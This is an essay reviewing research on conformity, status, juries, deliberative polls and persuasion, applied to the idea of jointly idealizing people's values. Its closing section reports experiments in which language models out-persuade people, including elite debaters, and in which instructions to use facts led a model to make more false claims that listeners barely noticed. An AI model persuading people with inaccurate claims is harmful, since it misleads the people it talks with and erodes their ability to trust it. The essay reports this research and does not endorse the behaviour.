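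An influence weight doesn't show whether the influence was fair. In DeGroot's model, a friend who remembered that the restaurant bill included wine would have the same weight as a bully whom everyone was afraid to contradict, if both swayed the group equally.

### Whether values can be counted twice

Ideal reasoners would presumably not suffer from persuasion bias. On a factual question, they would work out where each opinion came from and count each independent source once, weighted by its accuracy. The organizer would lose the extra influence from being at the center. Joan would gain nothing by trusting only herself, since the others could see that she had no new evidence.

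If moral realists are right, a similar correction could apply to values, but Ines would find the sources hard to count. Nine hundred people who think eating meat is acceptable might have reached that view separately, or they might all have absorbed it from one culture before they were old enough to question it. An extrapolator could examine their upbringing, but it would need a theory of which early influences count as evidence and which as repetition.

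If there is no moral truth, it is less clear that repetition is a mistake. Suppose three friends are planning a holiday and one wants to go to the mountains. The others give way a little because they care about her. She keeps asking, and they give way a little more. They still want to agree with her after the first round, so they can move further without counting any evidence twice. They may also have learned from her persistence that she cares about this more than they do. Repeated averaging therefore makes more sense here than it does for facts.

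That defense works for decisions about what to do together. The friends can go to the mountains and still think the sea is nicer. In a joint idealization, Ines would have to change what she values as well as what she is willing to accept, and wanting to get on with Joan is a poor reason to change her values. The defense also lets stubborn people pass for people who care deeply, since both keep asking. The averaging rule can't distinguish between them, though an extrapolator that could examine their minds might.

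Repetition can sometimes teach people about values too. Ines spent a summer in the slaughterhouse. By August she had few new facts to learn, but she may have understood what it was like for the animals better than on her first day. A rule that ignored everything after the first day would have missed that. Advertisers also use repetition to make people care about things, so an extrapolator couldn't count all repetition or ignore all of it.

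Even a perfect correction for repetition would leave the larger group with an advantage. Suppose there are fifty good arguments on each side of the farming question, and each of the 100 people thinks of one at random for the side they start on. The ninety will come up with about 42 different arguments between them, and the ten with about nine. If everyone ignores duplicates, they still hear more than four times as many arguments for the majority's side, even though the two cases are equally strong. With enough time, the ten would find the other 41 arguments, unless they changed their minds first.

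## Experiments on status, numbers and persuasion in human groups

Even if the ninety and the ten knew the same arguments, the ten might give way to the ninety. People sometimes follow a group because they don't want to stand out, or because they assume so many others can't all be wrong. Experiments can help distinguish these causes.

It also matters whether people change their minds or only what they say. If Ines agrees with Marek only to end a tiring evening, psychologists call it public compliance. An extrapolator that could examine her mind would find that she still objects, so her idealized values would change only if her private view did.

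### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed students a line and asked which of three others had the same length. The answer was easy to see, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for the experimenter, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists recount such experiments, emphasizes that about two-thirds of the answers were independent, although about 75% of participants gave in at least once.

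Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people, mostly students, in Bern. Participants facing five confederates answered incorrectly 33% of the time. A small reward of one Swiss franc per correct answer reduced the error rate by about a quarter, to 25%.

Asch also varied the number of confederates. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives his participants' error rates as 2.8% against one confederate, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Asch concluded that adding more made little difference. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, combined 125 experiments that used Asch's task and found a large average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. Among people who answered aloud in the same room as the majority, ten more people in the majority would add only about half a standard deviation. But apart from one of Asch's own groups, whose size he reported inconsistently,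 none of the experiments used a majority larger than nine, so they can't show whether 900 people are more persuasive than nine.

A majority's unanimity seems to matter more than its size. Bond notes that conformity can almost disappear when the majority is not unanimous, so having one ally might help Ines more than facing fewer opponents.

In 15 of the 125 experiments, participants believed that the others would not see their answers. Conformity was about as strong in these experiments as when answers were public, which suggests that some people did come to doubt what they saw. It rose with the size of the majority when people sat in separate booths, but fell when they sat together. Bond suggests that a large unanimous group may have made people suspicious, or that they resisted its pressure in private. Only four experiments showed the fall, so it may not be real.

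### Moral and political opinions

Experiments on opinions are more relevant to joint idealization than experiments on perception, because Ines can't check whether killing a cow is wrong the way she could check a length with a ruler. However, many of these experiments record only what people say in front of others.

Franzen and Mader asked their participants five political questions after the line task. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Everyone answered aloud, and the participants may not have thought much about these questions before.

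Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, tested whether people change their moral judgments to match a group's. At home, 103 students in Poland read about 20 people, such as a woman who spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and judged whether each was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, after three confederates had given the opposite answer. The students switched 43% of the time, less often when the person had harmed someone (32%) than when the person had been unfair (52%). In a second study, 138 students in Britain wore virtual reality headsets and met three avatars instead. They switched 28% of the time, and it made no significant difference whether they thought humans or an AI controlled the avatars.

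These figures probably overstate the pressure. The researchers picked behavior that people find hard to judge, and they had no comparison group that answered twice without being pressured. With only two options, some students would have changed their answer anyway.

Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, separated public from private change. They asked students at Penn State whether the university had been right to fire its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Thirty-four students each discussed this for at least half an hour with two to four confederates who all took the opposite side, then voted in secret. Another 24 read a summary of the same arguments alone. In the secret vote, 13 of the 34 had changed sides, compared with 2 of the 24 readers. Most of the 13 had also changed their position aloud,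 and about a tenth of the participants gave in only aloud. One participant told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it openly.

So most of the change was private, even on a question tied to the students' identity. The comparison doesn't isolate social pressure, because a confederate, unlike a printed summary, could answer a student's objections. The sample was also small, and 16 students had taken part in a pilot without random assignment. Excluding those 16 raises the p-value to 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

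In a larger study without confederates, *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) had 47 groups of four discuss ten moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Each person first rated the proposed action privately on an eight-point scale. The group then had 140 seconds to agree on a rating, and afterwards each person gave another private rating. The average distance between people's private ratings and the group's rating fell by half, and the variance within groups fell by about 42%. Participants didn't have to please the others with their last rating, but they gave it within 30 seconds of the discussion, while still facing one another. The study also had no comparison group that spent the time thinking alone.

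There is some evidence that such changes fade. Keshmirian (2022) found that groups were more willing to accept harming one person to save others than their members were alone, both before and after the discussion. The members also felt less anxious during and after the discussion, which may have made breaking a moral rule easier to accept.

Group discussion can also make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save others. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, people chose the sacrifice 52.9% of the time when they answered by intuition, 43.7% after thinking alone and 37.0% after a group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that adults also became less willing to make the sacrifice in groups, while adolescents as a whole hardly changed. Because the direction of the effect varies, a designer can't correct for discussion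 by subtracting a fixed bias from the result.

People can also influence one another's values without arguing. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, 68 participants made moral decisions before and after watching a peer who behaved either well or badly toward others. The participants' preferences came to resemble the peer's.

Ines may be harder to persuade than the average participant. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* describes evidence that strong moral convictions resist social influence. People feel that if they gave up such a belief, they would no longer be themselves. In an online study, *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory showed people how other participants had rated moral dilemmas. Those who judged by consequences conformed more often, and to a greater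 degree, than those who judged by principles. If this carries over to long discussions, people with firm principles would gain influence for the same reason that a stubborn Joan does in DeGroot's model, whether or not their principles are better.

### Consistent minorities

A minority can also influence a majority. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six. Two of the six were confederates who called every slide green, and the other four said "green" about 8% of the time. This effect was much weaker than that of Asch's majorities. But Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) recall that the minority also influenced people's private responses, and they designed a test of whether a minority could change what people saw.

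Moscovici and Personnaz showed participants blue slides and asked them to name the color of each slide and then of the afterimage they saw on a white screen. The afterimage of blue is yellow or orange, while that of green is reddish-purple. Participants who had heard a confederate call the slides green shifted their reports of the afterimage toward reddish-purple, but only if they thought the confederate belonged to a minority. The shift was larger once the confederate had left. Moscovici and Personnaz replicated the result, but other laboratories have had mixed success.

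The usual explanation doesn't depend on the afterimages. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Minority Influence* explains that people often accept a majority's position without much thought, especially on questions they don't care about. They don't accept a minority's position as readily, so a minority can persuade them only by making them think. When people change their opinions after careful thought, they are more likely to change them in private too.

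Mendelberg (2002), in *The Deliberative Citizen*, reviews decades of research on group discussion and lists the conditions under which minorities succeed. Minorities have to be consistent without seeming dogmatic. Even then, they often change people's views on a related issue rather than the one under discussion. For example, Ines might fail to persuade Marek about farming but still change his mind about zoos.

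Some of the other conditions are bad for minorities in a joint idealization. Minorities have much more influence on how people perceive reality than on matters of opinion. One study found that a minority lost all its influence on the majority when its members belonged to a conspicuous outside group. Groups that have to reach a decision may also override an inflexible minority that they would have listened to in a discussion that didn't require one. An extrapolator that made people talk until they agreed would create the worst conditions for Ines.

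### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction most of its members already lean, which psychologists call group polarization. Mock juries inclined to punish severely become more severe after deliberating, while lenient ones become more lenient. Fulay and Roy (2025) describe in *The Empty Chair* an experiment in Colorado in which liberals moved left on three political issues after talking among themselves, and conservatives moved right. They add that like-minded groups can become less extreme if the discussion has enough structure.

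One explanation is that people want to look at least as good as the rest of the group. If everyone in the group cares about animals, each person may try to care a little more than average. Another explanation is that the majority has a larger pool of arguments, as ninety people would compared with ten.

Mendelberg describes a 1978 test in which the psychologists Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein brought together two opposing groups of equal size. The groups should move apart if people mainly want to be good members of their own side, and toward each other if people respond to new arguments. The groups mostly moved closer, but the explanation based on new arguments did worst on capital punishment, the question that depended most on values.

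In another experiment, mock juries set two kinds of payment. Jurors influenced one another mainly through information when they decided how much would compensate the victim, which is a largely factual question. Social pressure mattered more when they decided how much extra the defendant should pay as punishment. Mendelberg concludes that advocates of deliberation should promote it for questions of fact and look for alternatives on questions of value. Joint idealization would do the reverse if the extrapolator supplied the facts and left people to discuss their values.

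The ratings from the 47 groups also show polarization. Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, looked at the 98 discussions in which all four members started on the same side of a dilemma. After these discussions, the members' private ratings were on average 0.19 points closer to an end of the eight-point scale. In mixed groups, ratings moved about as far toward the middle. The shift is small, but the discussions lasted less than two and a half minutes.

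Sobeh and colleagues also checked the recordings for which arguments people had voiced. When a group was split two against two, both sides came up in about 75% of discussions. When it was split three against one, both came up in only about 60%. In the rest, the group heard only one side even though its members disagreed. A lone dissenter who stayed silent may have complied without changing her view. But the other three never heard her reasons, and that could affect what they believed in private.

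### Status in mock juries

In the 1950s Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues had people deliberate as mock juries and recorded who spoke. Mendelberg reports that three of the twelve jurors typically made more than half of the statements. Jurors with better jobs, more income or more education spoke more and made more suggestions, and the others thought them more accurate. A later set of mock juries showed that higher-status jurors talked more but weren't more accurate. Over 20% of jurors in that study said almost nothing.

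High-status jurors supplied more of the arguments, and other people may also have deferred to them. These studies can't easily separate the two advantages. Sociologists developed expectation states theory to explain the deference. According to the theory, people use status to guess who will be competent at a task, even when status is irrelevant to the task, and then defer to whoever they expect to do better.

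In a 1968 test of the theory, the sociologist James Moore asked junior college students to judge whether patterns of squares contained more black or more white. Each student then saw a partner's supposed answer and could revise her own. Moore told some students that their partners were at Stanford and others that their partners were in high school. The students who were told high school stuck to their own answers more often. The partners couldn't speak, so the difference didn't come from some partners talking more than others. Joan would presumably benefit in the same way from being a doctor. But the students were judging patterns rather than moral questions, and they may have revised their answers without changing their minds in a lasting way.

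Another kind of standing depends on what a person knows. The psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and his colleagues asked groups of three to decide whether a defendant should get the death penalty. As Mendelberg recounts, the members who had the most arguments in common with the others had the most influence, regardless of how good their arguments were. In a second experiment, on parole decisions, the researchers gave one member more of the arguments the others already knew and put that member in the minority. These members won over a doubtful majority two-thirds of the time, and the converts were confident in their new view. Ines lacks this advantage, because only she has seen the slaughterhouse.

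### Good arguments and convincing speakers

The best-known attempt to separate the influence of arguments from that of speakers is the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

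In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, Petty and Cacioppo played students a recorded proposal to require an extra exam for graduation. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and the proposal came either from an expert commission or from a high school class. Students who thought the exam could affect them responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it would start ten years later responded mostly to the source.

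Attempts to repeat work of this kind have had mixed results. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to confirm that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu found the effect in 2017 after changing the procedure in several ways, including using longer messages.

People sometimes ignore the quality of the reasons they are given on moral questions. In *Justification optional*, 1,269 people received advice on a moral dilemma, either with or without an ethical justification. They accepted the advice no more readily when it came with a justification, whether they thought it was from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. This fits the model if the participants had little reason to think hard about an imaginary case.

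Confidence may also persuade people without any argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 participants judged ordinary interpersonal dilemmas. Some saw how controversial a case was, how certain a group felt, or both, but none saw the group's reasons. When explaining their judgments, participants mentioned the controversy most often, and their own group's certainty more often than another group's.

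Marek's skill is different, since he persuades by finding better points. The experiment closest to his case paired people who enjoy hard thinking with people who don't and asked them to discuss a legal case. According to Mendelberg, those who enjoyed thinking had more influence, partly because they produced more arguments, and more valid ones, for the view they already held. Such people also have stronger opinions and tend to resist arguments against them, even good ones, which adds to their influence.

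### What idealization would remove

Idealization should remove much of the conformity Asch found. Wood (2000), in *Attitude change*, traces influence to people's concerns about themselves, about other people and the rewards or punishments they control, and about understanding reality correctly. An extrapolator could give Ines the facts and make sure nobody punishes her for disagreeing. Removing her concern about herself would be harder, because if she wants to be the sort of person Joan respects, that wish may be one of the values the extrapolator is supposed to respect.

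An extrapolator could also avoid counting public compliance as agreement by examining what people believe. Members of small minorities in mock juries often vote with the majority while still disagreeing in private, so a final show of hands would count them as converts. But the extrapolator would also have to deal with silence during the discussion, as in the groups split three against one.

If the elaboration likelihood model is right, Joan's status should matter less to people who know more and care about the answer, but it may still matter. In 1994 the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran gave students reviews of an answering machine, supposedly from either a trusted consumer magazine or a store's sales leaflet. When the arguments were clearly strong or weak, students who thought their opinion was important judged the machine by the arguments. When the arguments were ambiguous,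 the source influenced even these students, because it affected how they thought about the arguments. Moral arguments are often ambiguous too, so Ines might think carefully about one of Joan's remarks for a month and keep interpreting it in the most favorable way.

Unlimited time may not make everyone think harder. Mendelberg cites a finding that people who don't enjoy thinking seek out more relevant information when they are short of time. To get them to think harder, an extrapolator would have to change their motivation, and so something about who they are, as well as giving them more time.

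The majority's larger pool of arguments would do more harm among careful thinkers, because they respond to arguments. More thought could also make the change in their views last longer. Giving everyone all the known arguments before anyone speaks would remedy this. It should also reduce the advantage that Kameda found, since everyone would share the same arguments. But it would not help Ines with a consideration that nobody has put into words yet, and the extrapolator would have to decide what counts as an argument.

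Marek's advantage is the least certain to disappear, because idealization would improve him too. If it made everyone think more like him, they might become as hard to persuade as the keen thinkers in the experiments. Group members might then influence one another less than people do now, and end up disagreeing more.

### Two minutes and a lifetime

Most participants in these experiments were students, and they usually faced strangers with little at stake. Friends might influence people less, because they tolerate dissent better, or more, because their opinion counts for more. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian version of Asch's experiment in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders. That suggests experiments with strangers may understate how much Joan could influence Ines, who has admired her for years.

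The length of the conversation matters even more. Suppose that, as in the 47 groups, each talk closes half the gap between a person's private view and a fixed group view. If people keep the full change between talks, ten talks close 99.9% of the gap. But if they return nine-tenths of the way to their original view after each talk, the gap before each new talk stays at about 95% of its original size, however often they meet. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory did not test whether the changes they measured lasted, and members of Keshmirian's groups drifted back toward their original views once they were alone. In a joint idealization, people might never be apart from the group, so they might not drift back.

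## What happens in real juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Jurors talk for much longer than two minutes, and they know someone may go to prison because of their decision. Even so, the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins.

### How often the first majority wins

In the 1950s the legal scholar Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American trials about their first ballots. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that the verdict most jurors favored on the first ballot became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel wrote that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

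A survey in 2000 and 2001 covered 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington, D.C., and the Bronx. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues count 160 of these juries that had a strong majority on the first ballot. Fourteen of those, about 9%, reached the opposite verdict. Eleven of the 14 had leaned toward conviction and then acquitted.

We can't tell from these figures how much the jurors changed one another's minds, partly because the first ballot often comes late. Only about two in ten jurors surveyed said their jury voted right away, and four in ten said it first voted midway through deliberations or later. By then someone like Marek might have won over several jurors, who would count as part of the first majority.

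A majority can also win without pressuring anyone. Jurors all hear the same evidence, so if it strongly supports conviction, most will favor conviction at once, and the rest may agree after going over it again.

Mock juries help to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of how many people hold each view. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the jurors started on one side, but the researchers had two of them argue for the other. Jurors then changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many people had started on each side. In another experiment, mock jurors considered three charges in turn. Their discussion mattered most for the first charge, while the size of each faction seemed to matter more for the later ones. If that is typical, faction size could matter more as a joint idealization moves from one question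 to the next.

Having an ally helps a minority hold out. Devine and colleagues pool results from twelve-person juries, most of them mock juries. When one juror started out against conviction, 2 of 25 juries hung, meaning they failed to agree. With two such jurors, 6 of 17 hung, and with three, 16 of 27 did. The minority didn't win an acquittal in any of these 69 juries. Real juries hang less often than mock ones, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them.

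### Private doubts behind a verdict

*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used the same survey of felony trials, which asked jurors what verdict they would have chosen if it had been entirely up to them. In 38% of juries, at least one juror would have chosen differently from the jury as a whole. There were 351 such jurors, about a tenth of the total. Of these, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out and hung the jury.

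Of the jurors who would have acquitted, 35% held out when most of the jury disagreed with them, compared with 12.5% of those who would have convicted. A juror's race, sex or education generally didn't predict dissent, but dissenters were more likely to say that one or two people had dominated the discussion.

The 269 jurors who went along with the verdict may not all have disagreed with it, because the question was ambiguous. Some may have given the view they held before deliberating, or the verdict they would have liked if they could have ignored the law. More than 40% of those who went along also said they had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about a quarter of other jurors, so many of them may have been torn.

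Forepersons are more often male, well educated and of high status. They do 25–35% of the talking, while an equal share in a jury of twelve would be about 8%. Devine and colleagues found no study in which forepersons had extra influence on whether a jury held a defendant liable. Forepersons seem to have more influence on how much the defendant must pay. In one study, the correlation between the foreperson's preferred amount before deliberation and the jury's final award was 0.44. Some of that correlation would exist even if forepersons had no extra influence, because all the jurors heard the same case. Still, deciding how strict farm standards should be is more like setting an amount than choosing between two verdicts.

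### How a Deliberative Poll works

Unlike jurors, participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method to find out what the public would think about an issue after learning about and discussing it.

Organizers invite a random sample of the public, pay people for taking part, and send them balanced briefing materials. They randomly assign participants to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes lightly. Between group discussions, everyone meets to question a panel of experts. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after the event. The organizers don't ask them to reach a joint decision, and they discourage shows of hands.

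Fishkin, Robert Luskin and colleagues used such questionnaires to test whether discussion distorts people's opinions. They pooled 21 polls, most of them in the United States and Britain, on subjects from foreign policy to health care. The data covered 139 issues and 5,736 people in 372 groups. Each of the 2,601 cases is one group's opinions on one issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted men, people with above-median education and people with above-median income as advantaged.

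| Possible distortion | Share of cases in which it happened | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Members become more alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation falls by 0.013 |
| The group moves toward the nearer extreme | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction, toward the middle |
| The group moves toward its advantaged members' starting view | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the advantage | Between 0.008 toward it and 0.015 away from it |

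These changes are small. If the opinions in a polling group started with a standard deviation of 0.245, a middling value, the average change would reduce their variance by only about 10%. By comparison, the variance of private ratings fell by about 42% in the 47 laboratory groups that discussed moral dilemmas.

People did change their opinions, by about 0.2 on average, which is a little less than one step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further. This is the best evidence that people with more status need not have more influence, at least over a few days and under careful rules.

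It is weaker evidence about persuasive skill. Marek's eloquence has little to do with whether he holds the typical opinion of educated men. If the best speaker in some groups favored strict farming standards and in others opposed them, their effects could cancel out in the average. The small change in the spread of opinions limits how strong such effects could have been. If everyone else in a group moved a fifth of the way toward its best speaker, the spread would fall by nearly a fifth, several times the drop that was observed. But other things people learned may have pushed their opinions apart and hidden part of the effect.

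The tests could also miss an influence that reached every group. Across the polls, the average opinion on an issue shifted by about 0.09 in one direction or the other. Since the groups met separately, much of that shift probably came from what they shared, such as the facts, the briefing materials and the experts. An extrapolator would influence everyone in the same way.

The researchers conclude more broadly that discussion probably moved people toward their "full-consideration attitudes", the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and thought. These closely resemble idealized values. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe such attitudes. They infer that people were weighing the merits because the usual signs of social pressure were missing. A group could pass all three tests and still move away from what its members would conclude after unlimited thought. It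 could also fail a test for a good reason, such as the advantaged members happening to be right.

### What critics and outsiders have found

Kim (2025) reports in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* that critics fear people with fewer social advantages will struggle to argue logically and will defer to others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that discussion drives groups to extremes. Sunstein (2000) quotes a warning that once a group starts to polarize, its members become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus.

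Mendelberg adds that bringing two groups together can increase bias and conflict if one is much larger than the other. Members of the smaller group become more conscious of their membership, which makes cooperation harder. Random assignment in a Deliberative Poll does not prevent this, because people who hold an uncommon view will be in the minority in most groups.

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues accept that other kinds of organized discussion sometimes produce strong versions of all three distortions, but they claim that deliberation doesn't have to. Since they were testing a method they had helped to develop, evidence from other researchers is especially valuable. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied small groups in a large randomized experiment and found that people persuaded one another without the groups becoming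 more extreme.

### Like-minded and mixed groups in Winterthur

If discussion among unequal people is risky, organizers could let people talk first with those who agree with them. Devine and colleagues describe a similar mock-jury experiment, in which four of six jurors started on one side of a death penalty case and two on the other. Juries that discussed the case together from the start usually chose death. Other juries first split into two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they had a majority. None of these juries chose death, and most hung.

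The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, lets randomly selected residents distribute public arts funding. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) analyzes its final meeting in April 2024, which 35 people attended. The participants had already voted online on 56 projects. A computer program placed people with similar votes together in six groups, and each group ranked five projects. The organizers then mixed the groups and repeated the exercise. The rankings from both rounds determined how to spend half of the 381,500 francs available.

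The mixed groups' choices followed the online votes closely, but the like-minded groups' choices didn't follow them to a statistically significant degree. Seven projects were funded mainly because of the like-minded round, and three mainly because of the mixed round. Participants also found the like-minded round easier. In a survey, 76% agreed that the like-minded round's decisions reflected their preferences, compared with 55% for the mixed round.

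Yang and Bachmann also measured how well each group's choices matched each member's own votes. Among participants aged 33 or younger, the median score fell from 0.33 in the like-minded round to 0.28 in the mixed one. Among those over 42, it rose from 0.23 to 0.34. Only the change for the younger third was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.047). The researchers tested three age groups and both sexes, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result if there were no real effects. The scores are therefore weak evidence that older people dominated the mixed groups, although one participant did comment that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say".

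Another problem with the comparison is that everyone did the like-minded round first, so some differences may be due to tiredness or to having already discussed the projects. The scores also compare a group's choices with votes that people cast before the meeting, so they can't show whether a young participant who lost in the mixed round was outvoted or changed her mind, which is the distinction that matters for Ines.

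### Who comes, who speaks and who shifts

Inequality can begin with who takes part. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* examines the Lisbon Citizens' Assembly, which did not reserve seats for different social groups. Its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. A joint idealization could avoid this imbalance by including everyone.

Evidence on who speaks is mixed. In Deliberative Polls, advantaged and disadvantaged people have spoken for about the same length of time. But in discussions between politicians and ordinary citizens, the politicians dominated and scored higher on measures of the quality of their contributions. Women scored higher than men on these measures. The politicians' advantage probably combines skill, status and knowledge of the subject, so it is hard to tell which of these would survive idealization.

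Lindell cites studies finding that people who know less about a subject tend to change their opinions more. We would expect this if they are learning. It also gives well-informed people more influence, because people who move less have a larger influence weight in a model like DeGroot's. Idealization would give everyone the same facts, which should remove the part of the gap in influence that comes from ignorance, but not any part that comes from stubbornness or practice at arguing.

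### Why the laboratory and the field may disagree

In laboratory experiments, people often conform to a majority and defer to status, but Deliberative Polls show little sign of either. The two settings differ in so many ways that nobody yet knows which differences matter most.

Moderators may keep a confident speaker from taking over. Balanced briefing materials include arguments that a minority might not have thought of, and the majority can read them even if no one dares to raise them. Random assignment puts people with different opinions in the same group, whereas many of the groups that became more extreme in experiments were like-minded to begin with.

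The lack of a joint decision probably matters too. The 47 laboratory groups had to settle on one rating, and juries on one verdict. People in a Deliberative Poll only have to work out what they think, so they have less reason to give in. They also give their final answers in private. Yang and Bachmann, by contrast, describe a workshop in Taipei where 44 volunteers discussed how to regulate AI and voted before and after on a live display. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53% changed their answers and the standard deviation fell by a quarter. Yang and Bachmann warn that such displays may pull people toward the prevailing opinion, and suggest some secret voting.

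Part of the disagreement may come from what gets published. Psychologists designed many of the laboratory studies to produce conformity, and a striking effect is easier to publish than a weak one. People who organize public forums have the opposite incentive, since they want to show that their forums work. The 21 polls were also not a random sample of countries or issues. No one knows how much either kind of selection affects the findings.

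### What a joint idealization could copy

The extrapolator could easily copy the practice of collecting answers privately, since it could examine people's beliefs directly. It could also tell people to reach their own conclusions instead of a common one. That would mean giving up the hope that conversation will settle everything, and leaving more disagreement for the aggregation rule to resolve.

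Balanced briefing materials would be harder for an extrapolator to provide. The organizers of a Deliberative Poll can ask both sides of a familiar debate whether a briefing is fair. The extrapolator would have to write briefings on moral questions that nobody has debated yet, and people on the losing side could not complain to anyone outside the process.

Random groups would be simple to arrange but would not help a small minority much. The groups in the 21 polls had about 15 members on average. If 10% of people share Ines's view, about 21% of random groups of 15 will have nobody who holds it, and another 34% will have only one. More than half of the groups would therefore lack a pair of allies like those who made mock juries harder to unite. The extrapolator could seat people with rare views together, but it would then be deciding which views to group this way.

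A Deliberative Poll also ends after a few days, and people go back to friends and newspapers that the organizers didn't choose. A joint idealization might not give them that break. If the spread of opinions fell by 5% at each meeting, as it would in a polling group that started at 0.245, it would have shrunk by more than 90% after 50 meetings.

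## Experiments with AI persuaders, mediators and simulated groups

In a large idealization, an AI would do the work of today's organizers and moderators, and would also have to predict how each participant responds. Researchers have begun to test AI systems as persuaders, mediators and stand-ins for discussion participants.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, the model was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average set-up, they finished 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did.

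A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. An instruction to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the plain request. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

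The most persuasive models also made more false claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Another model made more false claims when told to invent information, but became no more persuasive. An extrapolator limited to true statements could therefore still be very persuasive if it had enough of them.

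### Champion debaters and typing speed

Marek's advantage over Ines is skill, and a later experiment measured how much skill affects persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Ordinary people moved their listeners 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, and AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

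The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

Champion debaters beat ordinary people by only 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. This is mildly reassuring for Ines, because skill may not count for much in one short exchange. But typing speed may partly hold skilled people back. If idealization lets everyone think and speak much faster, people with more to say can say all of it. That would help Marek, but also the majority, which has more arguments.

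Knowing more about an issue only partly protected listeners. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable listeners and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

### How much of the change lasts

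In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their later participants after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

An extrapolator that examined Ines's values right after a conversation might therefore record a change that would mostly fade within a year. A joint idealization might not give her a year between conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with a persuasive AI add up.

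People's ratings may not show how they will act, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behavior.

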